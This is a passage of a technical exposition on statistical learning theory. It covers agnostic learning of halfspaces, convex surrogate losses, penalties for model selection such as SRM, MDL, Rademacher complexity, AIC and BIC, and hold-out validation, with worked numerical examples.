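The proof uses one fact about the class, that some polynomial of degree r lies within ε of the best halfspace, on average over the inputs. The average distance between the labels and the best halfspace is 2·opt, because the two differ by 2 wherever the halfspace is wrong. The nearby polynomial is therefore at most 2·opt + ε from the labels on average, and the fitted polynomial does at least as well on the sample, up to sampling error. Rounding with a random threshold t gives an expected error of at most half this distance. If p(x) = 0.6 and the label is 1, the rule errs only when t is above 0.6, which has probability 0.2, half the distance from 0.6 to 1. The expected training error is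 thus at most opt + ε/2. The repetitions make it very likely that at least one rule does almost this well, and uniform convergence for halfspaces over the expanded features extends the bound to new inputs. The learner is improper because it returns a polynomial rule rather than a halfspace.

Ordinary least squares is simpler but does not give this guarantee. Flipping one label changes |p(x) − y| by at most 2, but it changes (p(x) − y)² by 4|p(x)|, which can be very large. Kalai and colleagues could prove only an error bound of 8·opt + ε for a least-squares version on the corners of a cube.

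The degree r depends on the input distribution. A polynomial cannot jump from −1 to +1 as a halfspace does, so it is inaccurate close to the boundary, and it also grows without limit far from the origin. A Gaussian puts little probability in either place, while an adversarial distribution could put all its inputs there. Kalai and colleagues needed no assumption about the input distribution for one class, disjunctions, which equal 1 when at least one of a list of conditions holds. Polynomials of degree about √n can approximate disjunctions at every corner of the cube. This gives a running time of roughly 2^√n, which is less than exponential in n but not polynomial.

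*Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, 2026) proves the best general bound on the degree for Gaussian inputs. A degree of order log(1/ε) × Γ²/ε² is enough for any rule, where Γ is the rule's Gaussian surface area. Γ measures how much probability lies near the rule's boundary. It is the probability of a thin layer around the region where the rule answers +1, divided by the layer's thickness. A halfspace through the origin has Γ of about 0.4.

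They first smooth the rule, replacing its value at each input with an average over randomly perturbed inputs. Smoothing changes the rule mainly near its boundary, so the resulting error depends on Γ. The smoothed rule can be expanded in Hermite polynomials, the natural building blocks for Gaussian inputs. The high-degree terms shrink exponentially, so truncating the expansion at degree r adds little error. More smoothing increases the first error and reduces the truncation error, and balancing the two gives the bound. The running time is about n^r, where r has the following order, ignoring logarithms of 1/ε.

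| Class | Surface area Γ | Earlier bound on r | New bound on r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | constant | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Thresholds of degree-s polynomials | s | s²/ε⁴ | s²/ε² |
| Intersections of s halfspaces | √(log s) | log s/ε⁴ | log s/ε² |
| Convex sets | n^(1/4) | √n/ε⁴ | √n/ε² |

These running times are polynomial in n for halfspaces at any fixed ε, but they are far from practical. At ε = 0.1, the explicit bound on the degree for a halfspace through the origin is about 2,400, and with only ten features a polynomial of that degree has more than 10^27 terms.

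There is little room for faster algorithms. Tiegel showed that, if the lattice problems are hard, learning halfspaces with Gaussian inputs takes time close to n^(1/ε²). *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends a related limit to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the excess error to 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) for any c above 0.

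### Accepting a multiple of the lowest error

Efficient algorithms exist if an error of C·opt + ε is acceptable. Huang and Juba credit Diakonikolas and colleagues with a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves this for halfspaces through the origin, under a family of input distributions that includes the Gaussian. For Gaussian inputs, Daniely's algorithm works for any fixed C greater than 1.

A simple method comes close to the error of the best halfspace, opt. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Kalai and colleagues use the average of all the inputs labelled +1 as the weight vector. Without noise, this average points straight at the positive side of the true halfspace, and an adversary who corrupts a small fraction of the labels can tilt it only a little. The resulting halfspace has error of order opt × √log(1/opt), plus ε.

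Like the factor of 2.1 in the voting learner of Asilis and colleagues, a constant C does little harm only when opt is small. With C = 3 and opt = 0.25, the guarantee allows an error of 0.75, which is worse than guessing. Constant-factor guarantees are therefore useful mainly when the class is nearly right. Achieving them efficiently also requires an assumption about the input distribution, since Daniely's hardness result rules out every constant C for arbitrary distributions.

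A factor of 2 can also appear for reasons unrelated to computing time. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) considers a target in H and an adversary who corrupts a fraction η of the labels, and measures error against the clean target instead of the observed labels. Suppose two possible targets differ only on one input, which has probability 2η. Whichever target is true, the adversary can make the labels on that input an even mixture of 0 and 1. Any fixed answer is then wrong with probability 2η for one of the targets, while a coin toss on that input is wrong with probability η for both. Blanc's learner returns a randomised rule and achieves η + ε for every class of finite VC dimension. It is efficient if a fast procedure for ERM exists.

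### Testing the assumption before trusting the answer

If the inputs are not Gaussian, an algorithm that relies on Gaussian inputs may return a very bad rule without any warning. The assumption cannot be checked directly, because no finite sample can establish that a distribution is close to Gaussian in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. Even testing whether 100 yes/no features are uniformly random takes on the order of 10^15 examples.

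Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, therefore proposed testing only the properties of the data that the learner needs. Their framework, testable learning, pairs a learner with a tester that accepts or rejects the data. If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester must accept with high probability. For every distribution, it must be unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's error exceeds opt + ε. The tester can thus accept data that is far from Gaussian, as long as the learner's error is within this bound.

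For halfspaces, the tester compares the low-degree moments of the data, meaning the averages of products of a few features, with those of a Gaussian. If each feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability, its mean, variance and third moment match those of a standard Gaussian, but its fourth moment is 1 instead of 3, so a test that includes fourth moments rejects it. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that when enough moments nearly match, low-degree polynomials still approximate every halfspace, and L1 regression works. Their running time was n^(1/ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reports that later work reduced the exponent to about 1/ε², the same as without a test.

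For convex sets, testing increases the running time much more. With Gaussian inputs, an ordinary agnostic learner takes time n^(√n/ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester-learner pair takes time exponential in n. If the inputs come only from a fixed set of points, exponentially many in n, that were drawn from a Gaussian, then a smaller sample contains hardly any repeats, so the tester cannot distinguish it from Gaussian data and must accept it. If the points are also labelled by coin tosses, some convex set contains exactly the points labelled 1, because in high dimensions nearly every point lies outside the convex hull of the others. So opt is about 0, but the learner can only guess the labels of points it has not seen.

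Researchers have since extended testable learning to other assumptions. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies a tester that also checks an assumption about label noise, and *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) lists versions for when the distribution changes between training and use. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) describes a weaker variant that requires only an error of O(opt) + ε. In every version, the user gets no rule if the data fail the test.

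### Boosting weak agnostic learners

Boosting reduces the search for a good rule to many searches for slightly useful ones. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* measures a rule by its correlation with the labels, 1 − 2 × error, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect rule. A weak learner must return a rule whose correlation is at least γ times the best correlation in the reference class, minus a slack ε₀. For example, if the best hypothesis has error 0.25, its correlation is 0.5. With γ = 0.2 and ε₀ = 0.02, the weak learner must then return a rule with correlation at least 0.08, or error at most 0.46.

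Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed to come within ε of opt is

d·opt/(ε²(γ − ε₀)²) + d/(ε(γ − ε₀)²),

where d is the VC dimension of the class from which the weak rules come. The dependence on ε is the best possible. With d = 10, ε = 0.05 and opt = 0.25, the formula gives about 40,000. The best earlier bound, by Ghai and Singh, was of order d/(ε³γ³), or 10 million, and it required the slack to shrink along with ε. The new result needs only a γ larger than ε₀. A still earlier bound by Brukhim and colleagues comes to about 40 billion, although the definitions of a weak learner differ somewhat between these papers.

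The earlier algorithms are computationally efficient, whereas the new one takes exponential time because it uses the relabelling construction by Hopkins and colleagues. Boosting also cannot overcome the hardness of learning halfspaces, because an efficient weak agnostic learner with a fixed advantage would do noticeably better than guessing whenever opt is tiny, which Daniely's result rules out.

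### Convex stand-ins for the number of mistakes

Practitioners usually minimise a surrogate loss instead of the number of mistakes. They give each input a score s(x), predict its sign, and choose a loss that is a convex function of the margin y·s(x). The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the score of a correct prediction moves further from zero. Logistic regression uses log(1 + e^(−margin)), and support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). If the score is linear in the weights, the total loss is convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point.

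With a rich enough class this is sound. For the usual surrogates, the best score over all possible functions has the same sign as the Bayes optimal predictor, a property known as calibration. With a restricted class, the weights that minimise the surrogate can be very different from those that minimise mistakes. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, gave a one-dimensional example that is small enough to work through. Take 100 examples:

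| Input x | Label | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 5 |
| −0.1 | −1 | 45 |
| 0.1 | +1 | 45 |
| 1 | −1 | 5 |

The labels are noise-free and come from a function with four segments. A linear rule on a line can switch labels only once, so the class of linear rules is H_2, which is misspecified here. The best linear rule predicts −1 to the left of 0 and +1 to the right, and makes 10 mistakes.

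Logistic regression uses the score wx + b, and by symmetry its best b is 0. The average loss is then

0.1 × log(1 + e^w) + 0.9 × log(1 + e^(−0.1w)).

At w = 0, the first term rises with w at a rate of 0.05, while the second falls at a rate of only 0.045 because the 90 inner examples are ten times closer to 0. The loss is therefore lowest at a negative w, about −0.18, which reverses the best rule.

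| Slope w | Average logistic loss | Mistakes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.18 (the minimum) | 0.693 | 90 |
| 1 | 0.711 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.282 | 10 |

The same calculation works for the hinge loss, and for any convex surrogate whose slope at a margin of 0 is negative. A convex loss keeps growing as an example moves further onto the wrong side, so ten distant examples outweigh ninety near ones. By moving the inner examples closer to 0, Ben-David and colleagues showed that the error of the rule that minimizes the surrogate can come arbitrarily close to 1 for any nonzero opt, however small. For this data set, dynamic programming would find the rule with 10 mistakes directly, and anyone who counted the surrogate's training mistakes would notice the problem and could reverse its rule. With many features, a boundary that outliers have pulled out of place usually has no such simple repair.

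Surrogates do better when most examples are far from the boundary. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and some linear score with weights of length at most B gives all but a fraction ν of the examples a margin of at least 1. Minimizing the hinge loss over scores with weights of length at most B then gives an error of at most (B + 1)ν, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that no convex loss can improve this guarantee by more than a factor of 2. In the example, a margin of 1 at x = 0.1 requires B = 10, and ν is 0.1, so the bound is 1.1, which guarantees nothing. If only one example in 100 were an outlier, the bound would be 0.11.

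For other losses the dependence on B can be much worse, for instance exponential for the loss e^(−margin). Huang and Juba cite a proof that, even for Gaussian inputs, minimising a convex surrogate cannot guarantee an error within a constant factor of opt, because a factor of order √log(1/opt) is unavoidable. Other efficient algorithms do achieve a constant factor for Gaussian inputs.

### What H-consistency bounds restore

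Calibration concerns the class of all functions and an exact minimiser, but a practitioner has a restricted class and an approximate minimiser. H-consistency bounds apply to the class actually in use and, as *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) stresses, to approximate minimisers too. For logistic loss and linear scores with unrestricted weights, the bound has the form

(excess error) + G₁ ≤ √(2 × (excess logistic loss + G₂)).

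Both excesses are relative to the best member of H. G₁ and G₂ are the minimisability gaps for the error and the logistic loss. Each gap is the lowest average loss that a single member of H can achieve, minus the lowest average loss possible if the learner could choose a different member of H for each input.

If both gaps are 0, an excess logistic loss of 0.01 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.14, so minimising the surrogate leads towards opt. This bound scales with the square root of the excess loss, which is typical of smooth losses. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) proposes smooth losses for which the excess error instead shrinks in proportion to the excess surrogate loss.

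But misspecification can make the gaps large. In the example with 100 points, we can find a linear score that classifies any given input correctly with as large a margin as we like, so the loss is 0 if we choose a score separately for each input. The best single linear score has a logistic loss of 0.693, so G₂ is 0.693, and in the same way G₁ is 0.10. The excess error of the fitted rule is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the inequality becomes 0.90 ≤ 1.18, which would hold for any rule because no error exceeds 1.

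*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that the gap is 0 for the class of all functions and never exceeds the approximation error, measured in the same loss. A richer class can therefore make the bound useful again. Cubic scores remove the gap in the example, because −x(x² − 0.25) has the right sign at all four inputs and larger multiples of it bring the logistic loss arbitrarily close to 0. Logistic regression with cubic scores would make no mistakes on these data, but it needs more examples because its class has VC dimension 4 instead of 2. When training minimises a surrogate, using a class that is too small can increase the error by more than the approximation error, since the fitted rule may also be far worse than the best rule in the class.

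## Choosing a class by adding a penalty for complexity

A learner that could use either linear or cubic scores has to choose between the two classes from the data, and it cannot do so reliably by comparing training errors. Suppose the target has 100 equal segments and the learner runs ERM over H_50 on 2,000 noise-free examples. ERM can misclassify the 25 or so segments that contain the fewest examples, which brings its training error below 0.2. Since all the segments are equally wide, its true error is still at least 0.25. ERM has more room to lower its training error in this way when the class is larger.

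Structural risk minimisation (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced, corrects for this:

1. Before seeing any data, fix a sequence of classes H_1, H_2, and so on.
2. Run ERM in each class, which gives a rule ĥ_k for each k.
3. Add to the training error of ĥ_k a penalty C(k), chosen so that the total is unlikely to be below the true error.
4. Return the rule with the smallest total.

### The oracle inequality

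Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, showed that any reliable estimate of error yields a good penalty. Suppose that for each k there is an estimate R_k of the error of ĥ_k that is seldom much too low:

P(error(ĥ_k) > R_k + t) ≤ c·e^(−2Nt²) for every t > 0.

Here c is a constant and N is an effective sample size, usually a fixed fraction of m. Give each class the total

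T_k = R_k + √(ln k / N),

and let the penalty C(k) be T_k minus the training error of ĥ_k. The proof that this works has two halves.

The first half bounds how far the true error of the chosen rule can exceed its total. For a single class, error(ĥ_k) exceeds T_k by more than t with probability at most c·e^(−2N(t + √(ln k/N))²). The square in the exponent is at least t² + ln k/N, so this probability is at most c·e^(−2Nt²)/k². The sum of 1/k² is less than 2, so by the union bound the probability that the excess is more than t for at least one class is below 2c·e^(−2Nt²), however many classes there are. Integrating this bound over t then shows that the error of the chosen rule exceeds its total by at most √(ln(ce)/(2N)) on average.

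The second half bounds the total itself. Let h*_k be the best rule in H_k and opt_k its error. The chosen rule has the smallest total, so for every k

chosen total ≤ training error(ĥ_k) + C(k) ≤ training error(h*_k) + C(k).

The second inequality holds because ERM picks the lowest training error in H_k. The rule h*_k does not depend on the sample, so its training error is opt_k on average. Adding the two halves gives

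expected error of the chosen rule ≤ min over k of [opt_k + expected C(k)] + √(ln(ce)/(2N)).

This is an oracle inequality, because it compares the method with a learner whom an oracle has told which class to use. The proof does not require any class to contain the target, so every opt_k may be positive. Not knowing which class to use adds two terms to the bound, √(ln k/N) inside C(k) and the term at the end. With N = m/2 and c = 1, which the VC dimension allows, these terms are 0.068 and 0.022 for k = 100 and 2,000 examples.

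The inequality also covers the union of all the H_d, which has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size suffices for every target. SRM needs more examples for a target with more segments, but the number needed does not depend on the distribution of inputs. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls this nonuniform learnability and proves that a class has it exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension.

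### A jump in the segments problem

To see which class the minimum favours, take the noise-free target with s equal segments and use √(d/m) as the penalty for H_d, leaving out constants and logarithms. The quantity to minimise is

(1/2)(1 − d/s) + √(d/m).

The first term falls linearly as d grows, while the second rises steeply at first and then more slowly. Their sum is therefore concave in d, so its minimum is at one end of the range, and the best choice is either the simplest class or the full d = s. The totals below are for s = 100 and use the exact error of 0.5 for H_1.

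| Examples | H_1 | H_10 | H_50 | H_100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 324 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

The totals for H_1 and H_s are equal when √(s/m) = 1/2 + √(1/m), or m = 4(√s − 1)². This is roughly 4s for large s and 324 for s = 100. With 200 examples, the total is 0.57 for H_1 and 0.71 for H_100. By this bound, even someone who knows that the target has 100 segments should then use a constant function, although no constant function matches the target. Flipping one label in five reduces the difference in error between the two classes from 0.5 to 0.3, which moves the switch to H_100 from 324 examples to 900.

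The jump depends on the segments being equally wide. If a few were wide and many were narrow, the first few cuts would remove most of the error, and the best d would grow gradually with m.

### Penalties based on the size of the class

The simplest real penalties use only the capacity of each class and the sample size. Bartlett and colleagues derive

C(k) = √((V_k ln(2m) + ln 4)/m) + √(2 ln k/m),

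where V_k is the VC dimension of H_k. Lugosi and Wegkamp (2004), in *Complexity Regularization via Localized Random Penalties*, give Vapnik and Chervonenkis's own version as γ√((ln S_k(2m) + ln k)/m), where γ is a constant and S_k(2m) is the largest number of labellings that H_k can produce on 2m inputs.

Vapnik's **guaranteed risk minimisation** uses a sharper inequality that takes account of the training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in a class satisfies

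error − training error ≤ √(a × error), where a = 4(ln S(2m) + ln(4/δ))/m.

Write ê for the training error. Solving this quadratic inequality for the error gives

error ≤ ê + (a/2)(1 + √(1 + 4ê/a)).

A rule that fits perfectly has penalty a, which is of order d/m up to a logarithm. When ê is much larger than a, the penalty is about √(aê). If we simplify a to d/m, the jump in the segments problem comes at 180 examples instead of 324. But with the full constants and δ = 0.05, a is about 0.93 for H_100 on 2,000 examples, so the better rate does not yet help.

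**Minimum description length** (MDL) measures complexity in bits. The learner describes the labels in the sample by first describing a rule and then listing its mistakes, and chooses the rule with the shortest total. In the segments problem, a rule with d segments needs one bit for its first label and about log₂ of the number of ways to place d − 1 switches in the m − 1 gaps between examples. If the rule makes j mistakes, listing them takes about log₂ of the number of ways to choose j examples from m. Dividing by m gives approximately

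H(d/m) + H(ê),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). On 2,000 noise-free examples, the best constant rule needs about 2,000 bits, nearly all of them for its mistakes. A rule with 100 segments needs about 565 bits and makes no mistakes.

A version of MDL comes with a guarantee. Fix a code for the hypotheses before seeing the data, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. If L(h) is the length of the codeword for h, the numbers 2^(−L(h)) then sum to at most 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each h with a share δ·2^(−L(h)) of the permitted failure probability gives, for all hypotheses at once,

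error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √((L(h) ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a codeword of 50 bits adds 0.10 and one of 500 bits adds 0.30.

### Penalties measured on the data

The usual objection to penalties based on capacity is that they are far too large, because they must hold even for the worst distribution. In the segments problem, if ERM over H_100 puts each cut midway between two neighbouring examples with different labels, its rule gives every new input the label of the nearest example. On 2,000 clean examples this rule has an error of about 0.025, while the VC penalty for H_100, before the ln k term, is 0.64. On 200 examples its error is about 0.24, half that of the constant function that the bound favoured.

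Bartlett and colleagues therefore estimate from the sample how easily each class overfits. Their **maximal discrepancy** penalty splits the sample into halves and finds the rule in H_k whose training errors on the two halves differ most:

max over h in H_k of (training error on first half − training error on second half).

If a class contains a hypothesis that does well on one half of the sample and badly on the other, the class can fit accidents of the sample. ERM alone is enough to compute the maximum discrepancy. If we flip every label in the first half, run ERM on the altered sample, and let ê′ be the lowest training error, then the discrepancy is 1 − 2ê′, because a mistake on a flipped label is a correct answer on the original one.

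**Rademacher complexity** averages the same kind of quantity over random flips. Let σ_1, …, σ_m be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The penalty is

M_k = the average over σ of the maximum over h in H_k of (2/m) Σ σ_i·[h errs on example i],

where the bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Flipping the labels with σ_i = +1 turns every label into a fair coin toss, so M_k equals 1 minus twice the average lowest training error on random labels. A computer can estimate it by running ERM on several randomly relabelled copies of the sample. On 2,000 examples the best function with 100 segments still gets about 30 per cent of random labels wrong, so M is about 0.40. The full penalties for H_100, including the terms for k, are then about 0.54 with Rademacher complexity and 0.71 with the VC dimension.

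That is an improvement, but 0.54 is still about twenty times the true gap. At 200 examples the Rademacher penalty does not help H_100. Random labels on 200 points switch about 100 times, so a function with 100 segments can fit nearly any such labelling, and M is close to 1. The penalty is large because it measures how well the class can fit random labels, even though the data in this problem contain no noise.

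**Localised penalties** address this by considering only the rules that ERM might plausibly return. Lugosi and Wegkamp compute the Rademacher complexity of the rules in H_k whose training error is at most 16ê_k + 15u_k, where ê_k is the lowest training error in H_k and

u_k = 16(4 ln S_k + 9 ln(mk))/m,

with S_k now the number of labellings that H_k can produce on the actual sample. If R is the resulting average, with 1/m in place of 2/m in the formula for M_k, their penalty is

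8R + 20 ln(mk)/m + 2√(ln(mk)/m)·√(8ê_k + 7u_k),

capped at 1. The oracle inequality then has, for each class, an estimation term of order √(opt_k·ln S_k/m) + ln S_k/m, apart from a ln(mk) term that matters only for small classes. This is the dependence on opt that gives faster rates when the best hypothesis is nearly right. Lugosi and Wegkamp chose the constants for readable proofs, and it shows: for H_100 the restriction excludes no rule at all until there are about a million examples.

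These penalties require ERM, which is computationally hard for classes such as halfspaces. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the same approximate search procedure can be used both to fit the rule and to compute the penalty. If the procedure always finds the best rule in some smaller subset of H_k, the guarantee applies to that subset.

### Finding the right constant

A penalty can have the right shape and still be too large or too small by a factor of ten. In *Data-driven Calibration of Penalties for Least-Squares Regression*, Arlot and Massart (2008) note that theorists had proved oracle inequalities for Rademacher penalties only with a factor of 2, which practitioners omitted, and that nobody knew the best constants for localised penalties. They estimate the constant from the data using the slope heuristic, which Birgé and Massart introduced.

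The ideal penalty is the true error of the fitted rule minus its training error. Apart from a small fluctuation, this gap is the sum of two parts. The first is how much lower the fitted rule's training error is than that of the best rule in the class, and the second is how much higher its true error is. In least-squares regression, which predicts a number and measures error by the squared difference, the two parts are nearly equal. A penalty smaller than the first part fails badly, because training error plus penalty keeps falling as the class grows and the method selects one of the largest classes. The first part is therefore the minimal penalty, and the ideal penalty is about twice as large.

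When the penalty is too small, the selected class is huge, which is easy to see in the data. The procedure multiplies a penalty of the right shape by a constant K and increases K from 0. At some value K_min, the size of the selected class drops abruptly from huge to moderate, and the procedure then sets K to 2K_min.

Birgé and Massart proved that this works for Gaussian noise of constant size and fixed inputs. Arlot and Massart extended the result to random inputs and noise that varies in size and need not be Gaussian, but only for functions that are constant on each cell of a partition. They conjecture that the restriction to these functions is technical, and cite simulations in which the method did well in clustering, genomics and estimating oil reserves. Neither proof covers the 0–1 error of classification. In all these settings, one can instead estimate each rule's error on examples kept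 out of training. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues compared that approach with penalties on the segments problem.

### AIC and BIC

Statisticians developed similar criteria for models that assign probabilities to the data. If a model has p adjustable parameters and L is the highest probability (or probability density) that it can give to the observed data, the two best known are

AIC = −2 ln L + 2p and BIC = −2 ln L + p ln m,

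and in each case the analyst picks the model with the lowest value. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) comes from estimating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a fitted model is from the true distribution. Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the choice of the most probable model, and *lassopack* (2019), a paper on regression software, notes that it gives every model the same prior probability.

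AIC and BIC differ in how they treat a parameter that has no effect. In large samples, adding one such parameter raises 2 ln L by a random amount that exceeds 2, the increase AIC requires, about 16 per cent of the time. AIC's error rate does not fall as the sample grows further. BIC accepts the parameter only if the increase exceeds ln m, which happens about 0.6 per cent of the time at m = 2,000 and ever more rarely after that. BIC, unlike AIC, is consistent, meaning that if the true model is among the candidates, the probability of selecting it tends to 1 as m grows.

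Consistent selection makes estimates less accurate in some cases. Suppose we must only decide whether to keep one regression coefficient or set it to 0. AIC keeps it if its estimate is more than √2 standard errors from 0, while BIC requires more than √(ln m) standard errors, which is 2.76 at m = 2,000. The table gives the average squared error of the resulting coefficient, in squared standard errors.

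| True coefficient | Always keep | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 2.65 standard errors | 1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |

BIC does better when the coefficient is exactly 0, but much worse when it is small and nonzero, because it then discards the coefficient more than half the time. As m grows, the worst case for BIC grows in proportion to ln m, while the worst case for AIC stays bounded. Yang proved in 2005 that this conflict is general. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), no selection method in regression can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal (achieving the best possible worst-case rate of error).

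### What to aim for when no class is true

If every candidate is wrong, there is no true model to identify. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, illustrate this with autoregressive models, which predict each value of a series from the k values before it. They simulated three processes and fitted models with k up to 15 to samples of 100 to 3,000 values. When the true order was 3, the model with k = 3 predicted best at every sample size. When the data came from a process that no finite k describes exactly, the best k increased with the sample size. Ding and colleagues conclude that selection consistency cannot be achieved in this case, since it makes no sense to look for a fixed best model.

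Their third process had true order 10. With 2,000 or more values the true model predicted best, but with 100 or 500 it did not, because estimating ten coefficients added more prediction error than omitting some of them. Similarly, in the segments problem, H_100 always contains the target, but a smaller class predicts better when there are few enough noisy examples.

The reasonable aim in such cases is efficiency, which requires the selected model's excess loss relative to the true distribution to approach the lowest among the candidates. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) reports that AIC is efficient for autoregressive models when no candidate is true, and that BIC is not. De Kock's *Bayesian Model Selection for Misspecified Models in Linear Regression* (2017) traces this difference to BIC's prior, which fixes every effect outside the model at exactly 0, whereas AIC allows such effects to vary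 around 0.

AIC is not always the right choice when the models are wrong. In the simulations of *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012), BIC sometimes estimated a function that no finite model contained much more accurately than AIC did, and AIC sometimes did much better when one model was true. Performance depended on whether one model clearly stood out at the given sample size. A model that narrowly beat several others may predict almost as well as possible, but Ding and colleagues warn that drawing scientific conclusions from its particular variables can be seriously misleading.

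The agnostic guarantee belongs with prediction, because it limits only how often the learner errs.

### Does this justify preferring simple explanations?

Sterkenburg (2024) argues in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that results like these support a narrower claim than Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference, although textbooks often present them as a proof of it. The bounds depend on the capacity of a class, not on how simple any one rule in it looks. For example, a class containing only the function with 100 equal segments and its opposite has VC dimension 1, the same as the class of constant functions. A learner who put that class first in the sequence would find the target almost at once. Description length does not justify the razor either, because a rule that is short in one language can be long in another.

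The guarantees also depend on the sequence of classes, which the learner must fix before seeing the data. Otherwise the learner could put a complicated rule that fits the sample perfectly in a class of its own and give it the smallest possible penalty. The theory does not justify ordering polynomials by degree or step functions by number of segments.

One objection is that the penalty merely encodes an assumption that the world is simple. The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity in induction stand in for specific background facts and work only when those facts hold. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) replies that penalising complexity is a good strategy even without that assumption. Sterkenburg proves that for any class of infinite VC dimension, any hypothesis in it and any large enough sample size, there is a distribution on which ERM's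 error exceeds that hypothesis's by at least 1/48 with probability above 1/45. In the proof, a random third of the inputs are labelled against the hypothesis, and ERM fits these wrong labels wherever an input appears only once. Dividing the class into a sequence of subclasses and penalising the later ones restores a guarantee.

Dividing a class into a nested sequence is worthwhile even when the whole class has finite VC dimension. Suppose the sequence has 100 classes with VC dimensions 1 to 100. If the best rule lies in the 25th class, the bound for SRM is a little over half the bound for ERM on the largest class. If it lies only in the 100th, the bound for SRM is about 2 per cent larger than the bound for ERM.

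This comparison is not enough by itself, since someone who turns to SRM because the bound for ERM is useless gains nothing from a slightly worse bound. Sterkenburg answers that the outcome of the selection is informative. A rule from an early class with low training error probably has low true error. High training error in an early class, or a choice from far along the sequence, suggests that the sequence does not suit the problem and that the learner should start again with a different one.

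Sterkenburg acknowledges a gap in the argument. The theorem rules out ERM, but no result shows that every method with guarantees like SRM's must trade fit for simplicity. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests rules on held-out examples, might be an exception. The argument also concerns only predictive accuracy on data from an unchanging distribution, so it gives no reason to believe that a simpler scientific theory is more likely to be true.

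## Choosing a class with held-out data

The **hold-out method** splits the sample into a training part and a smaller held-out part, so the learner can measure how far each fitted rule has overfitted instead of estimating it with a penalty. The learner runs ERM in each class on the training part and returns the fitted rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the held-out part. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces the idea to a 1931 study of regression equations, in which Larson stressed that people usually apply an equation to data other than those that produced it.

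### What 5,000 held-out examples guarantee

The held-out examples play no part in training, so every candidate is a fixed rule with respect to them. The earlier argument for a finite class, which combined Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound, therefore applies to the fitted rules. With K candidates and v held-out examples, every held-out error is within t of the true error with probability at least 1 − δ, where

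t = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2v)).

For 20 candidates, 5,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.026. With 95 per cent confidence, every candidate's held-out error is within 0.026 of its true error, and the chosen rule's true error exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2t, or about 0.052.

This bound does not depend on the VC dimensions of the original classes. The candidates need not come from ERM, so the bound also covers heuristics for classes such as halfspaces, where ERM is computationally hard. With 1,000 candidates instead of 20, t rises only to 0.033.

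The candidates must be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out results, and repeated use of public test sets violates this condition. Holding out data also leaves fewer examples for training.

### A comparison with every other method

How much does that loss matter? In their 1997 comparison of selection methods, Kearns and colleagues proved a bound that covers any problem and any competing method. Let γ be the fraction of the sample held out. The competitor may be any method that picks one of the fitted rules and never picks a class whose index exceeds some fixed power of m. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

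hold-out error on m examples ≤ competitor's error on (1 − γ)m examples + O(√(ln(m/δ) / (γm))).

To prove this, we run both methods on the same (1 − γ)m training examples. The competitor must return one of the fitted rules, so it cannot do better than the best of them. By the calculation above, the hold-out method has error within 2t of that best rule's, and the number of candidates affects this bound only through a logarithm.

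Label noise at rate η multiplies the last term by 1/(1 − 2η), because it shrinks the differences in held-out error between candidates. At small sample sizes the term can be too large to be useful. With 2,000 examples, 200 of them held out, and 1,800 candidate classes, 2t is about 0.33. If one label in five is flipped, the term rises to 0.56, which is more than the 0.5 error of always answering 0 on the segments problem.

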